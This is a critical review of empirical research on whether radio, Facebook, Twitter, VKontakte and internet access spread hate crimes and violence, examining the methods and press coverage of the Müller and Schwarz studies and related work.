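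Radio was also the only source of news for most people in the Rwandan countryside, where few could read a newspaper. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as large in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was one standard deviation (6 percentage points) higher. One possible reason is that educated people could check what they heard against the independent press. Social media users can usually find a contrary view, although those who see only one side may never look for it.

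A broadcast reaches everyone at the same moment, and listeners know that their neighbours are hearing it too, which may help people act together. Militia violence rose sharply only in villages where the signal covered a large part of the area, although there were few such villages and the estimates are imprecise. Online posts reach scattered people at different times, but online platforms, unlike radio, let users answer one another, form private groups and arrange to meet.

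RTLM's audience also lived among armed militias that were ready to act. These militias existed even at village level, handed out weapons and manned roadblocks, so a listener who wanted to join the killing did not have to find accomplices or plan anything. Without such organisation, the same words would have to persuade somebody to start an attack alone or with a few friends. Online speech is most comparable to RTLM's broadcasts when a government or an army uses a platform to tell its supporters whom to attack, because such posts can carry the same promise of impunity and the same threat to those who refuse.

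## Did Facebook spread attacks on refugees in Germany?

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Some local residents set fire to their hostels, beat them up in the street or sprayed Nazi codes on their walls. Unlike the killers in Rwanda, these attackers acted against the wishes of the state and risked prison. Most platform rules are meant to address this kind of situation.

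Müller and Schwarz (2017), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tried to measure Facebook's part in these attacks. They revised the study several times before the *Journal of the European Economic Association* published it in 2021. The figures below come from the May 2019 version (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), and the final article may differ in detail.

### Three thousand incidents and one Facebook page

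Two German organisations, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl, recorded 3,335 incidents against refugees between January 2015 and early 2017. They drew on police reports, the press and the federal government's answers to questions from a left-wing party. Two-thirds were property damage, a category that includes graffiti. The rest were 534 assaults, 339 incidents at demonstrations, 225 cases of arson and 11 cases still under investigation.

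Müller and Schwarz assigned each incident to one of 4,466 municipalities and one of 111 weeks, giving 495,726 municipality-weeks, nearly all without an attack. They measured attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers in the municipality, which gives small places a lot of weight. A single attack counts as 227 in a municipality with 44 asylum seekers, the highest value in the data, and as about 0.2 in one with 50,000. The main correlation held when they recorded only whether a municipality had any attack that week, and when they weighted municipalities by population.

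Müller and Schwarz measured hostility online using the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against admitting refugees. The page had more followers than that of any other German party. It let users post directly and, unlike the other parties' pages, set no explicit rules against racist comments. The researchers counted the posts each week that contained *Flüchtling*, German for "refugee". The weekly count averaged 84 and ranged from 2 to 259. In one post, the writer wondered whether the arrival of refugees was a plot to wipe out the Germans' genes in revenge for the Second World War. The count could include posts friendly to refugees, but the researchers found that the great majority agreed with the party.

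This count measures the national mood and doesn't show what anybody read. Visitors to the page could see ordinary users' posts, but those posts did not automatically appear in other people's feeds. In a week with 200 posts, AfD supporters were agitated about refugees, and the study assumes that people on Facebook then came across more hostility towards refugees.

To find out where Facebook users lived, the researchers identified 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something on the AfD page, looked up their profiles by hand and found a place of residence for 39,632. The average municipality had about 3 such users per 10,000 residents, or fewer than eight people. In a small town, one more person with a public profile could change the measure considerably.

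### Calm weeks and heated weeks

Attacks rose and fell with the number of posts, and municipalities with at least one AfD page user were three times as likely to have had an attack. Neither correlation is strong evidence that Facebook caused attacks, because news about refugees can prompt both posts and attacks, and large towns have more Facebook users and more attacks because they have more people.

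Müller and Schwarz's main regression makes a narrower comparison:

attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers = β × (local users × national posts) + γ × (local characteristics × national posts) + municipality effect + week effect + error

In a hypothetical pair of towns, the first has few AfD page users and the second has many. In a calm week the first has 1 attack and the second has 2. In a heated week they have 3 and 7. The municipality effects remove the 1 extra attack the second town always has, and the week effects remove the rise of 2 attacks that both towns share. That leaves (7 − 2) − (3 − 1), or 3 extra attacks, which β measures. The γ term allows for the possibility that richer, denser or more right-wing towns react more strongly to heated weeks regardless of what their residents do online.

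This design deals fairly well with reverse causation. An attack in one municipality might lead its residents to post, but it would barely change the national count, and the measure of local users does not change from week to week. If an attack causes a national outcry, the week effects absorb any resulting change common to all municipalities. Reverse causation is a real concern because *Hate in Word and Deed*, a study of everyday incidents in the United Kingdom, found that anti-Islamic speech online followed Islamophobic incidents offline rather than preceding them.

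To show how large β is, Müller and Schwarz compare the cities of Bochum and Hannover, which differ by about 2.86 AfD page users per 10,000 residents, or one standard deviation. They take a week in which the number of posts was one standard deviation below average and another in which it was one above, a difference of about 123 posts. The estimate of β is 0.369 after multiplication by 10,000 to make it readable, so the calculation is:

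0.369 ÷ 10,000 × 123 × 2.86 ≈ 0.013

Attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers rise by 0.013 more in the city with more users than in the other city. That extra rise is 35 percent of the national average, which was about 0.037 a week. A city with 10,000 asylum seekers would have one additional attack in about 77 such weeks.

The 35 percent figure does not mean that one city had 35 percent more attacks than the other, because the municipality effects remove any lasting difference between them. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for β implies a range from about 14 to 56 percent, and with the full set of 29 control variables the central figure falls to 27 percent.

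Müller and Schwarz ran the same regression for each type of incident. The separate coefficients add up to the total, so they show what the overall effect consists of:

| Type of incident | Number recorded | Share of the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 2,226 | 62% |
| Assault | 534 | 21% |
| Incidents at demonstrations | 339 | 11% (not statistically significant) |
| Arson | 225 | 7% |

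More than half of the effect is therefore damage to buildings, some of it graffiti. Müller and Schwarz write that violent crimes account for the whole correlation, but they count property damage as violent crime. They leave out demonstrations because that estimate is not statistically significant. But the estimated increase in demonstrations is about a third, relative to how often they occurred, which is close to the figure for property damage. The data are too limited to show that Facebook affected property damage but not demonstrations.

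### Is it Facebook or far-right feeling?

A town with many active AfD supporters on Facebook probably has many AfD supporters in its bars and sports clubs too. Suppose a local group of extremists attacks a hostel whenever refugees are in the news. Its members use the AfD page, so the town scores high on the study's measure, but they would have carried out the attack without Facebook. The municipality effects do not remove this bias, because the group attacks only in weeks when refugees are in the news. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), a post on an economics blog, made a similar objection, that the study's striking correlation came from measuring "essentially the same variable" twice.

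Schwarz replied in an interview with Euronews (2018) that the study compares municipalities with similar levels of right-wing activity but different levels of social media activity. He meant that the regression allows the effect of heated weeks to differ with a town's share of AfD voters. After controlling for AfD page users, the AfD's share of the vote no longer predicts a larger rise in attacks. Adding controls for the vote for a neo-Nazi party, the number of murders by neo-Nazis since 1990 and two measures of antisemitism in the Nazi era lowers β only from 0.369 to 0.360.

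That is a partial answer. The study has vote shares only for Germany's 299 election districts, so each figure covers about 15 municipalities on average. It has AfD page users for each municipality. When two variables reflect far-right feeling and one is measured much more finely, a regression will tend to attribute more of the correlation to that one. Voting for a party is also a weaker sign of commitment than arguing for it in public. And all 29 controls together reduce β by almost a quarter, to 0.285. Müller and Schwarz say this is because so many controls absorb real differences in Facebook use. It could equally mean that differences between towns explain part of the correlation, in which case unmeasured differences might explain more of it.

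The best reply is a test in which Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis using people who had interacted with Nutella's German Facebook page. Nutella appeals to all classes and regions, and it is hard to see why commenting on its page would be a sign of hatred towards refugees. They worked out where 21,915 of these users lived. Towns with many Nutella users also had a larger rise in attacks when the AfD page was full of posts about refugees, and the estimate was about as large as before. The result held again when they compared only municipalities in the same county, setting the third with the most Nutella users per head against the rest.

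The Nutella measure also has weaknesses. It counts only about five people per municipality and, like the AfD measure, includes only people who are active on public pages and disclose where they live. Towns with many such people may differ in ways that affect violence. They might have more young men, for example, and the study controls for age but not sex. Still, far-right feeling alone does not easily explain why a measure with no political content gives nearly the same result.

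Three further checks are weaker than they look:

- Posts on the AfD page about Islam, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. This counts against a general surge of anger as the explanation. But news about refugees would also produce more attacks on refugees without producing posts about the EU.
- The correlation was weaker when Germans were searching Google for Brexit, Donald Trump or the 2016 European football championship. Müller and Schwarz reason that these events crowded out the subject of refugees. They would have distracted newspaper readers and television viewers just as well.
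- The correlation was stronger where AfD users received more likes and comments. One standard deviation more likes per user raised β from 0.32 to 0.47. That fits the idea that hostility spreads through online networks, but a popular user may also be popular because the town already agrees with him.

### Weeks when people could not get online

For these reasons, Müller and Schwarz base their causal claim on a natural experiment. People sometimes lost access to Facebook for reasons unrelated to refugees. If Facebook was spreading hostility, a week of high anti-refugee sentiment should have led to fewer attacks where and when people could not use it.

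They studied nationwide Facebook outages and local internet outages. They searched newspapers for major Facebook outages and found eight, all of which coincided with spikes in complaints on a website where users report faults. For local outages, they used Heise Online, a technology news site that publishes users' reports of internet faults by telephone area code. They discarded faults shorter than 24 hours and kept the ones with the most reports per resident, which left 313 municipality-weeks with a severe internet outage. During these, local people posted and commented less on the AfD page, so they did not all switch to their phones.

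The outage regression adds one main term to the earlier equation:

λ × (outage × local users × national posts)

The equation also includes the outage by itself, combined with local users, and combined with national posts. λ is the coefficient on the product of all three variables, which economists call a triple interaction. In the example of the two towns, β corresponds to the 3 extra attacks in the town with many users. If an outage in a heated week prevented all 3, λ would equal −β.

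| | Facebook outages | Local internet outages |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 8 outages, whole country | 313 municipality-weeks |
| Change in attacks | down about 40% | down about 70% |
| β (no outage) | 0.398 | 0.369 |
| λ (change during an outage) | −0.327 | −2.037 |
| 95% confidence interval for λ | −0.69 to 0.04 | −3.65 to −0.42 |

In weeks with a Facebook outage, the estimated link between AfD page users and attacks fell by 0.327, from 0.398 to 0.071. Müller and Schwarz conclude that the outages "fully undo" the correlation. The confidence interval for the fall includes a complete fall to zero, but it also barely includes no change. With more control variables, the estimated fall grows to 0.386 and becomes statistically significant by the usual standard.

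To check whether these results could be a coincidence, the researchers ran the regression again with placebo outages. They picked 313 municipality-weeks at random, treated them as if the internet had failed, and repeated this 500 times. In 97 percent of the runs, the fake outages gave a statistically weaker result than the real ones. In the equivalent test for Facebook outages, which used eight randomly chosen weeks, the figure was 95 percent.

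### About two attacks to go on

The main text of the 2019 version does not give the number of attacks during the 313 local outages. A rough calculation, which is not in the study, gives the number to expect if the outages had made no difference. There were 3,335 attacks in 495,726 municipality-weeks, or 0.0067 per municipality-week. Multiplying by 313 gives 2.1, or about two attacks during outages in all of Germany over more than two years.

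A 70 percent fall would bring the expected number down to 0.6. Attacks come in whole numbers, so the real figure was presumably zero or one, or a few in places with many asylum seekers, where each attack carried little weight. If attacks happen independently of one another, chance alone would produce zero about 12 percent of the time, and zero or one about 38 percent of the time, so a simple count could not have met the usual 5 percent standard even if the outages had stopped every attack.

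The expected number might not be exactly two, but it is still only a handful. It would be higher if the outages fell in big cities during the worst months, and lower if they fell mostly in small places, which is plausible because the researchers selected outages by the number of reports per resident.

One more attack during the outages could have cancelled the estimated fall in attacks. The 70 percent figure comes from a fall of 0.026 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers. In a municipality with 2,300 asylum seekers, the average number, one attack equals about 4.3 per 10,000. Averaged over the 313 outage weeks, that is 0.014, or roughly half the estimated fall. In a municipality with 1,000 asylum seekers, one more attack would have offset the entire fall.

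Müller and Schwarz report a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of only 0.008 for this fall. That is hard to reconcile with so few attacks. If every outage had hit a municipality with 2,300 asylum seekers, the standard error would be about 0.02, and the fall of 0.026 would not be significant. Calculated from the variation across all municipality-weeks, it would be nearly 0.06. The reported figure is probably so small because the researchers estimated the variation in outage weeks from those weeks alone. If almost no attacks happened in them, they all look alike, and this method underestimates the role of chance.

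The placebo test is a better guide, because the fake outages also contained very few attacks. It suggests that the triple interaction would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. But by the arithmetic above, about 60 of the 500 fake sets should have contained no attacks, so the test compares one set of weeks with almost no attacks to many others like it. The researchers also placed the fake outages at random, whereas a single provider's failure can affect several municipalities in the same week, and a long one can continue into the next. The real outages therefore provide less independent information than 313 random weeks would.

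The size of λ is another reason for doubt. At −2.037, it is more than five times as large as the correlation it is supposed to cancel. Taken literally, it means that during an outage, heated weeks led to *fewer* attacks in towns with more AfD page users. Müller and Schwarz explain that an outage cuts people off entirely, while β reflects only the difference between heavier and lighter users. But the regression has a separate term for any effect of an outage in heated weeks that does not depend on the number of local users, and the estimate for that term was positive, though imprecise. The winner's curse is a simpler explanation for the size of λ, given how few attacks there were.

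Two of the researchers' robustness checks add only limited support because few attacks would be expected during the outages they examine. One uses a broader definition of outages that covers more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, in which we should still expect only about eight attacks. The other uses only incidents from official sources, which make up a little over half of the total. The result holds there too, but the expected number of attacks during outages falls to about one.

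The Facebook outages have the opposite problem, with enough attacks but too few weeks. Germany had about 30 attacks a week, so eight weeks would normally contain about 240, and a fall of 40 percent means nearly 100 fewer. Chance in individual attacks cannot explain a difference that large. But attacks came in waves, and if Facebook happened to fail in weeks that were quiet for other reasons, attacks would have been lower in hundreds of municipalities at once. The regression behind the 40 percent has no week effects that could remove such a shared shock, and its standard errors do not allow for one.

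How long Facebook was down also matters, because the study counts the whole week as an outage week. A three-hour failure would take up less than 2 percent of that week, and it is hard to believe that this could prevent 40 percent of the week's attacks.

The triple interaction for Facebook outages is the most convincing of these results. The regression includes week effects, so a quiet week nationwide would not produce the result, and its size is about what the theory predicts. But it depends on eight weeks, and about one in twenty random choices of eight weeks would give a result at least as strong. The Rwandan study had data on far more violence.

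Economists have mostly viewed this kind of research favourably. In their 2023 survey, *The Political Economy of Social Media*, Campante, Durante and Tesei write that economists and other social scientists now have credible evidence on many of social media's political effects, and they gave Müller and Schwarz a chapter on offline hatred. Müller and Schwarz also studied Twitter in the United States, using a different design, in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023). For Germany, the correlation between Facebook use and attacks in heated weeks is fairly robust, but the evidence from the outages adds less to it than the study's reputation suggests.

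### What else stops during an outage

Even a precise estimate would depend on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that an outage affects attacks only by keeping people off social media. An internet failure also blocks news sites, email, online forums and, for people without mobile data, messaging apps. Müller and Schwarz found that outages did not reduce attacks more in places with better broadband or more registered websites. They take this as evidence that social media matters and the rest of the internet does not. But with about two attacks expected, they were unlikely to find a difference even if there was one.

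They use the same check to answer the suggestion that would-be attackers were busy repairing their internet connection. They answer the objection that attacks went unreported during outages by pointing out that the records were compiled long afterwards. This is persuasive for arson and assault, but less so for graffiti that somebody cleaned off the next day.

An outage could also have postponed attacks rather than prevented them. If three men who planned to attack a hostel on Saturday could not reach one another and attacked it the following week instead, the regression would show a fall during the outage, although the refugees in the hostel would be no safer. The main outage regressions cover only attacks in the week of the outage, so they count a postponed attack the same way as a prevented one.

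Facebook outages isolate the platform's effect better than internet outages do, because the rest of the internet keeps working. But they also remove private messages, groups and event pages along with hateful posts and the system that ranks them, so the estimate measures the effect of the whole platform.

The published article puts more emphasis on speech than earlier versions did. An early abstract of *Fanning the Flames of Hate* said only that the effect shrinks during internet outages, and the 2019 abstract said that outages cancel it completely. The abstract of Müller and Schwarz (2021) mentions the outages but no longer says how much difference they made. It reports that right-wing posts are narrower and more loaded than news reports, and suggests that social media can propagate violent crime by helping extreme views to spread. This mechanism is plausible, but the difference between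 the posts and the news does not show that reading the posts led to attacks, rather than using the same platform to arrange a meeting.

### How the press reported it

The study appeared a few months after Germany passed a law allowing fines for platforms that left illegal posts online, and newspapers quickly reported on it. DW's *AfD Facebook posts spur anti-refugee attacks* (2017) reported a "direct link" between hate on social media and violence, and said local internet outages had reduced hate crime in some areas.

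The larger dispute began in August 2018 with an article in *The New York Times*, part of which the Social Science Research Council reproduced on its website. According to the article, immersion in an angry online world had helped lead a man in the small town of Altena to violence, and the town was one data point in a "landmark study". His case cannot show what he would have done without Facebook, and it had no special weight in the researchers' estimates.

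The newspaper's main statistic was that attacks rose by about 50 percent wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* quoted this and questioned whether the paper could support such bold claims. The 2019 version does not support the 50 percent claim as worded. Its municipality effects remove all lasting differences between towns, including those between towns with high and low Facebook use, so it measures only how much more strongly some towns react to a heated week. The closest figure in the study is the 35 percent for Bochum and Hannover, which requires a change in the national mood as well as a difference in local use. That figure also refers to people who were active on the AfD's page, not to Facebook use in general.

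Müller and Schwarz were more careful than the coverage. They argue that social media passes on hatred that has other sources, such as local xenophobia, and write that they are not claiming it "itself causes crimes against refugees out of thin air". The University of Warwick's press release, *Fanning the flames of hate*, likewise described social media as spreading existing tensions and perhaps pushing some potential attackers into violence.

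The second famous number, that Facebook drove one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence in Germany, came from an interview with the researchers. The Week turned this into "more than 300 attacks", under a headline saying they were almost certainly Facebook's fault. A tenth of 3,335 is 333, but the 3,335 incidents span two years and include graffiti.

The main text of the 2019 version gives no estimate of the share of attacks attributable to Facebook. Multiplying its β by the average number of local users and the average number of posts yields 0.0093 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers a week, a quarter of the average rate, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 40 percent of that rate. This calculation is cruder than anything the researchers published. It treats the whole correlation as causal and gives a village the same weight as Berlin. It also compares Germany with a version of itself in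 which nobody used the AfD's page or nobody posted about refugees there, which is far from anything in the data. A tenth is at the bottom of the range, and the true share could be well below that if far-right feeling accounts for most of the correlation.

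## Do the findings hold on other platforms and in other countries?

The German study compared calm weeks with heated ones, so it cannot show whether Facebook raised the number of attacks over the years or only shifted them into weeks when refugees were in the news. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) raises this problem and compares Russian cities over nine years. Müller and Schwarz's second study compares American counties over eight years. Both studies rely on chance events in a platform's early history. People join a network because their friends are on it, so a few early users can keep a town's usage higher than elsewhere for years.

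### Twitter and a festival in Texas

The FBI recorded about twice as many anti-Muslim hate crimes a year in 2015–2017, when Donald Trump first ran for president and took office, as in 2010–2014. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz found that the increase was larger in counties with more Twitter users. Those counties may also have had more Muslim residents or more diligent police, so the researchers used South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas, as an instrument.

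Twitter was about a year old when it promoted itself at the South by Southwest festival in March 2007. It showed tweets on screens in the hallways and let visitors join by text message, and daily tweets tripled to about 60,000. After the visitors went home, people around them joined too. Nobody has a list of where the visitors came from, so the researchers collected the 658,240 accounts that followed the festival on Twitter and counted how many in each county were created in March 2007. They found at least one such account in only 155 of about 3,100 counties.

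People who follow a technology festival may live in unusual places, so the regression controls for the number of followers who had joined Twitter in 2006, before the festival. The number of these earlier followers does not predict the increase in hate crime after 2015. It should if the places where such people live were simply more prone to hate crime in that period.

The estimate has two steps:

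log(Twitter users) = 0.44 × log(followers who joined in March 2007) + controls

change in log(hate crimes) = 0.159 × log(Twitter users predicted by the first step) + controls

The headline result is that anti-Muslim hate crime grew 32 percent more in a county with one standard deviation more Twitter use. One standard deviation is 1.76 on the log scale, or nearly six times as many users. Multiplying 1.76 by the coefficient of 0.159 gives 0.28, and e^0.28 is 1.32. But a difference of one standard deviation in the instrument changed Twitter use by only about 15 percent, which by the same arithmetic means about 2 percent more hate crime. The 32 percent figure therefore extrapolates far beyond the differences in Twitter use that the festival typically created.

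The estimated percentage also applies to the number of crimes plus one, because the researchers, as in the Rwandan study, added one to every count before taking logarithms. A county's average of 0.5 crimes would therefore nearly double, to 0.98, while an average of 20 would rise by about a third. Methods that avoid this problem gave similar results, so the direction of the effect does not depend on adding one.

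Several checks support a causal reading. Before 2015, hate crime did not grow faster in the counties with festival followers. Having followers of other festivals, such as Coachella and Burning Man, did not predict a rise in a county's hate crime, whether those followers had joined Twitter in March 2007 or in the month of their own festival. Car theft and other property crimes did not follow the pattern seen in hate crime. The instrument is also strong by the usual tests.

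The objection about reporting is harder to dismiss, because the FBI counts only incidents that local police classify as hate crimes. A national survey suggests that victims did not become more likely to go to the police, but Müller and Schwarz have no such data for individual counties. Twitter itself could have changed reporting. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research that used the same festival and found that Twitter lowered the Republican vote in the 2016 presidential election. If Twitter made residents more liberal, it may also have made victims more willing to report an incident and officers more willing to record a hateful motive.

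The figures for other crimes fit this suspicion. Total hate crime grew 31 percent more for each additional standard deviation of Twitter use, although crimes against Muslims are a small part of the total. Either Twitter encouraged hate crime of many kinds, or police in these counties became better at recording it.

The festival design measures the effect of using Twitter, not of reading hateful tweets. To measure the effect of content, Müller and Schwarz studied Trump's own tweets from 2017. News about Muslims might prompt both tweets and crimes, so they used the days he played golf as an instrument. He played on 92 days, a quarter of the year, and sent 15 of his 34 negative tweets about Muslims on those days. Anti-Muslim hate crime rose two days after such tweets. But the instrument's estimate is 18 times as large as the one from a plain regression, and it depends on very few tweets. Müller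 and Schwarz call this part of their work suggestive. Cable channels also talked more about Muslims after the tweets, so television may have carried the message to those who acted on it.

In *Race, Ethnicity and National Origin-based Discrimination in Social Media and Hate Crimes*, Relia, Li and colleagues (2019) analyzed 532 million tweets from 100 American cities. They separated tweets that attacked people over race or origin from tweets in which users described suffering such attacks. The proportion of attacks was associated with the number of hate crimes in a city, but the researchers warn that this does not show that the attacks caused the crimes.

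### What the replication confirmed

Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated the festival analysis and, apart from small rounding differences, got the same result of 32 percent more anti-Muslim hate crime per standard deviation of Twitter use. Müller and Schwarz deposited their data and code in a public archive, so anyone can try to reproduce the analysis.

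A computational replication checks whether the published number follows from the data and the stated method, and it can expose a coding error or a mistyped coefficient. It cannot show that FBI records track the real number of crimes, or that the festival affected hate crime only through Twitter (the exclusion restriction). Rerunning the regression repeats both assumptions and gives 32 percent even if they are false. A successful replication also adds no new crimes, counties or years, so it is not a second piece of evidence that Twitter causes violence.

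The researchers' choices change the estimate by more than rounding would. Founta and Specia report that the figure was 38 percent in an earlier version of the study. Akhtar and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they weighted counties by population, although it was stronger in urban areas. A weighted estimate better reflects Twitter's effect on the average American, so the 32 percent figure probably overstates Twitter's contribution to the national total.

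### The classmates of a Russian founder

Pavel Durov was a student at Saint Petersburg State University when he launched VKontakte (VK), a Russian network much like Facebook, in October 2006. At first, people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Durov's fellow students then drew in friends and relatives in their home towns, and VK use remained higher in those towns for years. By 2011, VK had 55 million users in Russia, while Facebook had 6 million.

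Bursztyn and colleagues used the number of students from each city who attended university with Durov as an instrument for VK use in 2011. Cities that send many students to Saint Petersburg may differ from others, so the regression controls for the number of students who attended several years earlier or later. The sample covers 625 cities and leaves out Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The data on hate crime in 2007–2015 come from SOVA, an independent Russian monitoring group.

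On average, VK had no clear effect. The estimate for a city with 10 percent more users is about 1 percent less hate crime, with a 95 percent interval from 8 percent less to 6 percent more. The researchers' main result is that the effect varied with earlier nationalism. They measured this by the 2003 vote for Rodina, a xenophobic party that won 9.2 percent nationally, three years before VK existed. Their estimates imply this formula:

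effect of VK = 0.052 + 10.034 × (Rodina's share of the city's vote − the average share)

Ten percent more VK users would mean about 0.5 percent more hate crime in a city with an average Rodina vote, and 5.5 percent more in a city 5 percentage points above the average. The study's best-known figure, 21.7 percent, applies to the city with the highest Rodina vote, which was about 21 points above the average according to the formula. The interval for that figure is wide, from about 5 to 47 percent.

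In the cities where Rodina did worst, VK may have reduced ethnic hate crimes. The estimate is a fall of 4.4 percent, and the interval just excludes zero. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the effect in these cities as close to zero. Since they treat a similar degree of certainty as evidence of an increase elsewhere, the possible decrease should be reported too.

Two weaknesses make all these numbers uncertain. The first is that the instrument is weak once the regression lets the effect vary with nationalism. The standard measure of its strength is 6.4, below the common threshold of 10, although the researchers use intervals that allow for this. The second is that their placebo test on 2004–2006 could easily have missed an existing difference in hate crime. It found no sign that places where VK later became popular already had more hate crime, but SOVA's data for those years are incomplete,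 with about 34 victims in three years compared with 291 in 2007 alone.

To test whether VK also changed attitudes, the researchers surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018. Half saw four harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half did the same with a fifth statement added, "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of people agreed with the fifth statement, without anyone having to admit it. About 38 percent did, while 33 percent admitted it when asked directly.

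According to the estimate, a 10 percent increase in VK users raised the hidden figure by 9.5 percentage points. This effect is too large to take literally, because the same formula implies that a city with 50 percent more users than another would have a share of xenophobes 39 percentage points higher, which is more than the entire national figure. VK may have increased hostility, but we cannot determine from this survey by how much.

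VK was also not the main influence on Russian hate crime. The yearly number of victims fell from 291 to 41 between 2007 and 2015, while VK grew from a student project into the country's largest social network. VK could still have slowed the decline in nationalist cities.

### Broadband, a president's phrase and Nazi radio

In *The Internet and Racial Hate Crimes*, Chan, Ghose and Seamans (2016) studied American counties from 2001 to 2008, mostly before social media became popular. Laying cables on steep ground is expensive, so they used the slope of the land as an instrument for the number of broadband providers. Each additional provider raised racial hate crime by about 21 percent. The average area had only 1.56 providers, so adding one is a big change in access. Flat counties may have grown or changed their policing faster than steep ones, and fixed effects would not remove such a trend.

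The national total is doubtful as well. In a 2015 manuscript, Chan and colleagues equate the 21 percent with 865 extra crimes a year, which implies a base of about 4,000. Elsewhere they give the annual average as 1,761, 21 percent of which is about 380.

*Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?* (Cao, Lindo and Zhong, 2022) reports the largest estimate in this field. Trump first tweeted the phrase "Chinese Virus" on 16 March 2020 and used it in four tweets two days later. On 20 March, reported incidents against Asian Americans more than doubled from the day before. The researchers estimate that incidents rose by 4,000 percent more in counties Trump had won in 2016 than in counties Hillary Clinton had won.

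That percentage is an increase from a very small base. The additional rise was 59 incidents per 100,000 Asian residents on one day, or one report in a county with 1,700 Asian residents. Over half of all the incidents were verbal harassment, and 12 percent were physical assaults, including coughing and spitting. Cao and colleagues found little evidence that assaults increased.

The centre that collected the reports also opened on 19 March, the day before the spike. The researchers reply that they dated each report by when the incident happened, and that people filed more reports on 23 March. But people who have just heard of a new reporting centre are most likely to report something recent. That tendency would not explain why pro-Trump counties had the larger spike, but one or two reports in small counties could.

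*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) predicted radio reception from transmitters and terrain, as the Rwandan study did. After the Nazis took power, their broadcasts led to more antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, and to fewer in places without one. Hostile broadcasts can also provoke the people they insult. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) found more anti-Serb graffiti and more votes for extreme nationalists in Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio.

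### When better communication reduced violence or changed nothing

Platforms let people coordinate as well as read, so studies of ordinary communication are also relevant. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into cells about 55 kilometres wide and found that organised violence was more likely in cells with mobile phone coverage. They argue that phones help armed groups recruit and plan. Phones also help journalists learn about violence, which would increase recorded violence even if actual violence stayed the same.

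Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found the reverse in Iraq, where insurgent attacks fell when mobile coverage expanded. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, they compared the growth of the network from 2004 to 2009 with records of attacks, and found declines both across whole districts and around new masts. Insurgents could call one another, but residents could also inform on them from the safety of their homes, and the army could listen in. Phone companies may have preferred to build where violence was already falling, but the comparison of areas around individual masts makes that less likely to explain the whole result.

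These two findings are compatible if the effect of a phone depends on who else can use it. African rebels often fought where the state was weak, while in Iraq a large army was ready to act on a tip. The same reasoning applies to a platform where police and potential victims can read public threats.

Hills and distance kept West German television out of a few regions of East Germany, including the area around Dresden. Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, found that the protests of 1989 spread no faster or further in places that could receive it, although many observers had assumed that television spread the revolution. The study looked at protest rather than violence, and people in Dresden could still hear Western radio and talk to relatives elsewhere.

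| Study | Source of variation | Outcome | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Schwarz | Twitter users who joined around a 2007 festival | Anti-Muslim hate crime, US | 32% more growth per standard deviation of use | Recording by police may have changed |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Home towns of VK founder's fellow students | Hate crime, Russia | For 10% more users, no clear average effect; 21.7% more where nationalism was highest | Weak instrument |
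| Chan and colleagues | Slope of land | Racial hate crime, US | 21% more per broadband provider | Flat counties may have changed faster |
| Cao and colleagues | Timing of tweets and county vote | Reported anti-Asian incidents, US | 4,000% more in Trump's counties on one day | Tiny base, mostly verbal abuse |
| Adena and colleagues | Radio reception | Antisemitic acts, Germany | More where antisemitism was old, fewer elsewhere | State persecution at the same time |
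| Pierskalla and Hollenbach | Mobile coverage | Organised violence, Africa | More | Phones also improve reporting |
| Shapiro and Weidmann | New mobile masts | Insurgent attacks, Iraq | Fewer | Firms may choose safer areas |
| Kern | Television reception | Protest, East Germany | No detectable effect | Other sources of news |

### Why effects appear where hostility already existed

The studies that find more violence mostly find it in places that were already hostile. Twitter use predicted more anti-Muslim crime only in counties with an organised hate group. Broadband had a significant effect only in areas with above-average segregation and many racist Google searches. VK had its largest effect where nationalism was strongest, and Nazi radio had its largest effect where antisemitism had the longest history.

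One explanation is that online speech rarely creates hatred but encourages people who already feel it. Chan suggests in NYU Stern's *Increased Internet Access Led to a Rise in Racial Hate Crimes* that people look for content that fits their beliefs. Bursztyn and colleagues add that a social network helps extremists find partners nearby, and they find a somewhat larger effect on crimes by groups. The American evidence does not support this second mechanism. The increase linked to Twitter came entirely from lone perpetrators, and broadband raised crimes by individuals without increasing the number of hate groups.

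Part of the pattern may be an artefact of adding one to the number of crimes before taking logarithms, as the Twitter, VK and broadband studies all do. Suppose a platform raises hate crime by half everywhere. A tolerant town goes from 0.1 crimes a year to 0.15, and a hostile town from 10 to 15. With one added, the tolerant town's figure rises by under 5 percent, from 1.10 to 1.15, and the hostile town's rises by 45 percent, from 11 to 16. The estimated percentage increase would be about ten times as large in the hostile town, although the true increase was 50 percent in both.

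The broadband comparison also does not prove that the effect differs between the two halves of the sample. The effect is significant in only one half, but the estimate for the other half may be less precise. The Russian study avoids this mistake by testing the difference directly. Even if the proportional effect were the same everywhere, most of the additional victims would live in hostile places, because those places already have more crime.

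### What selective publication could do

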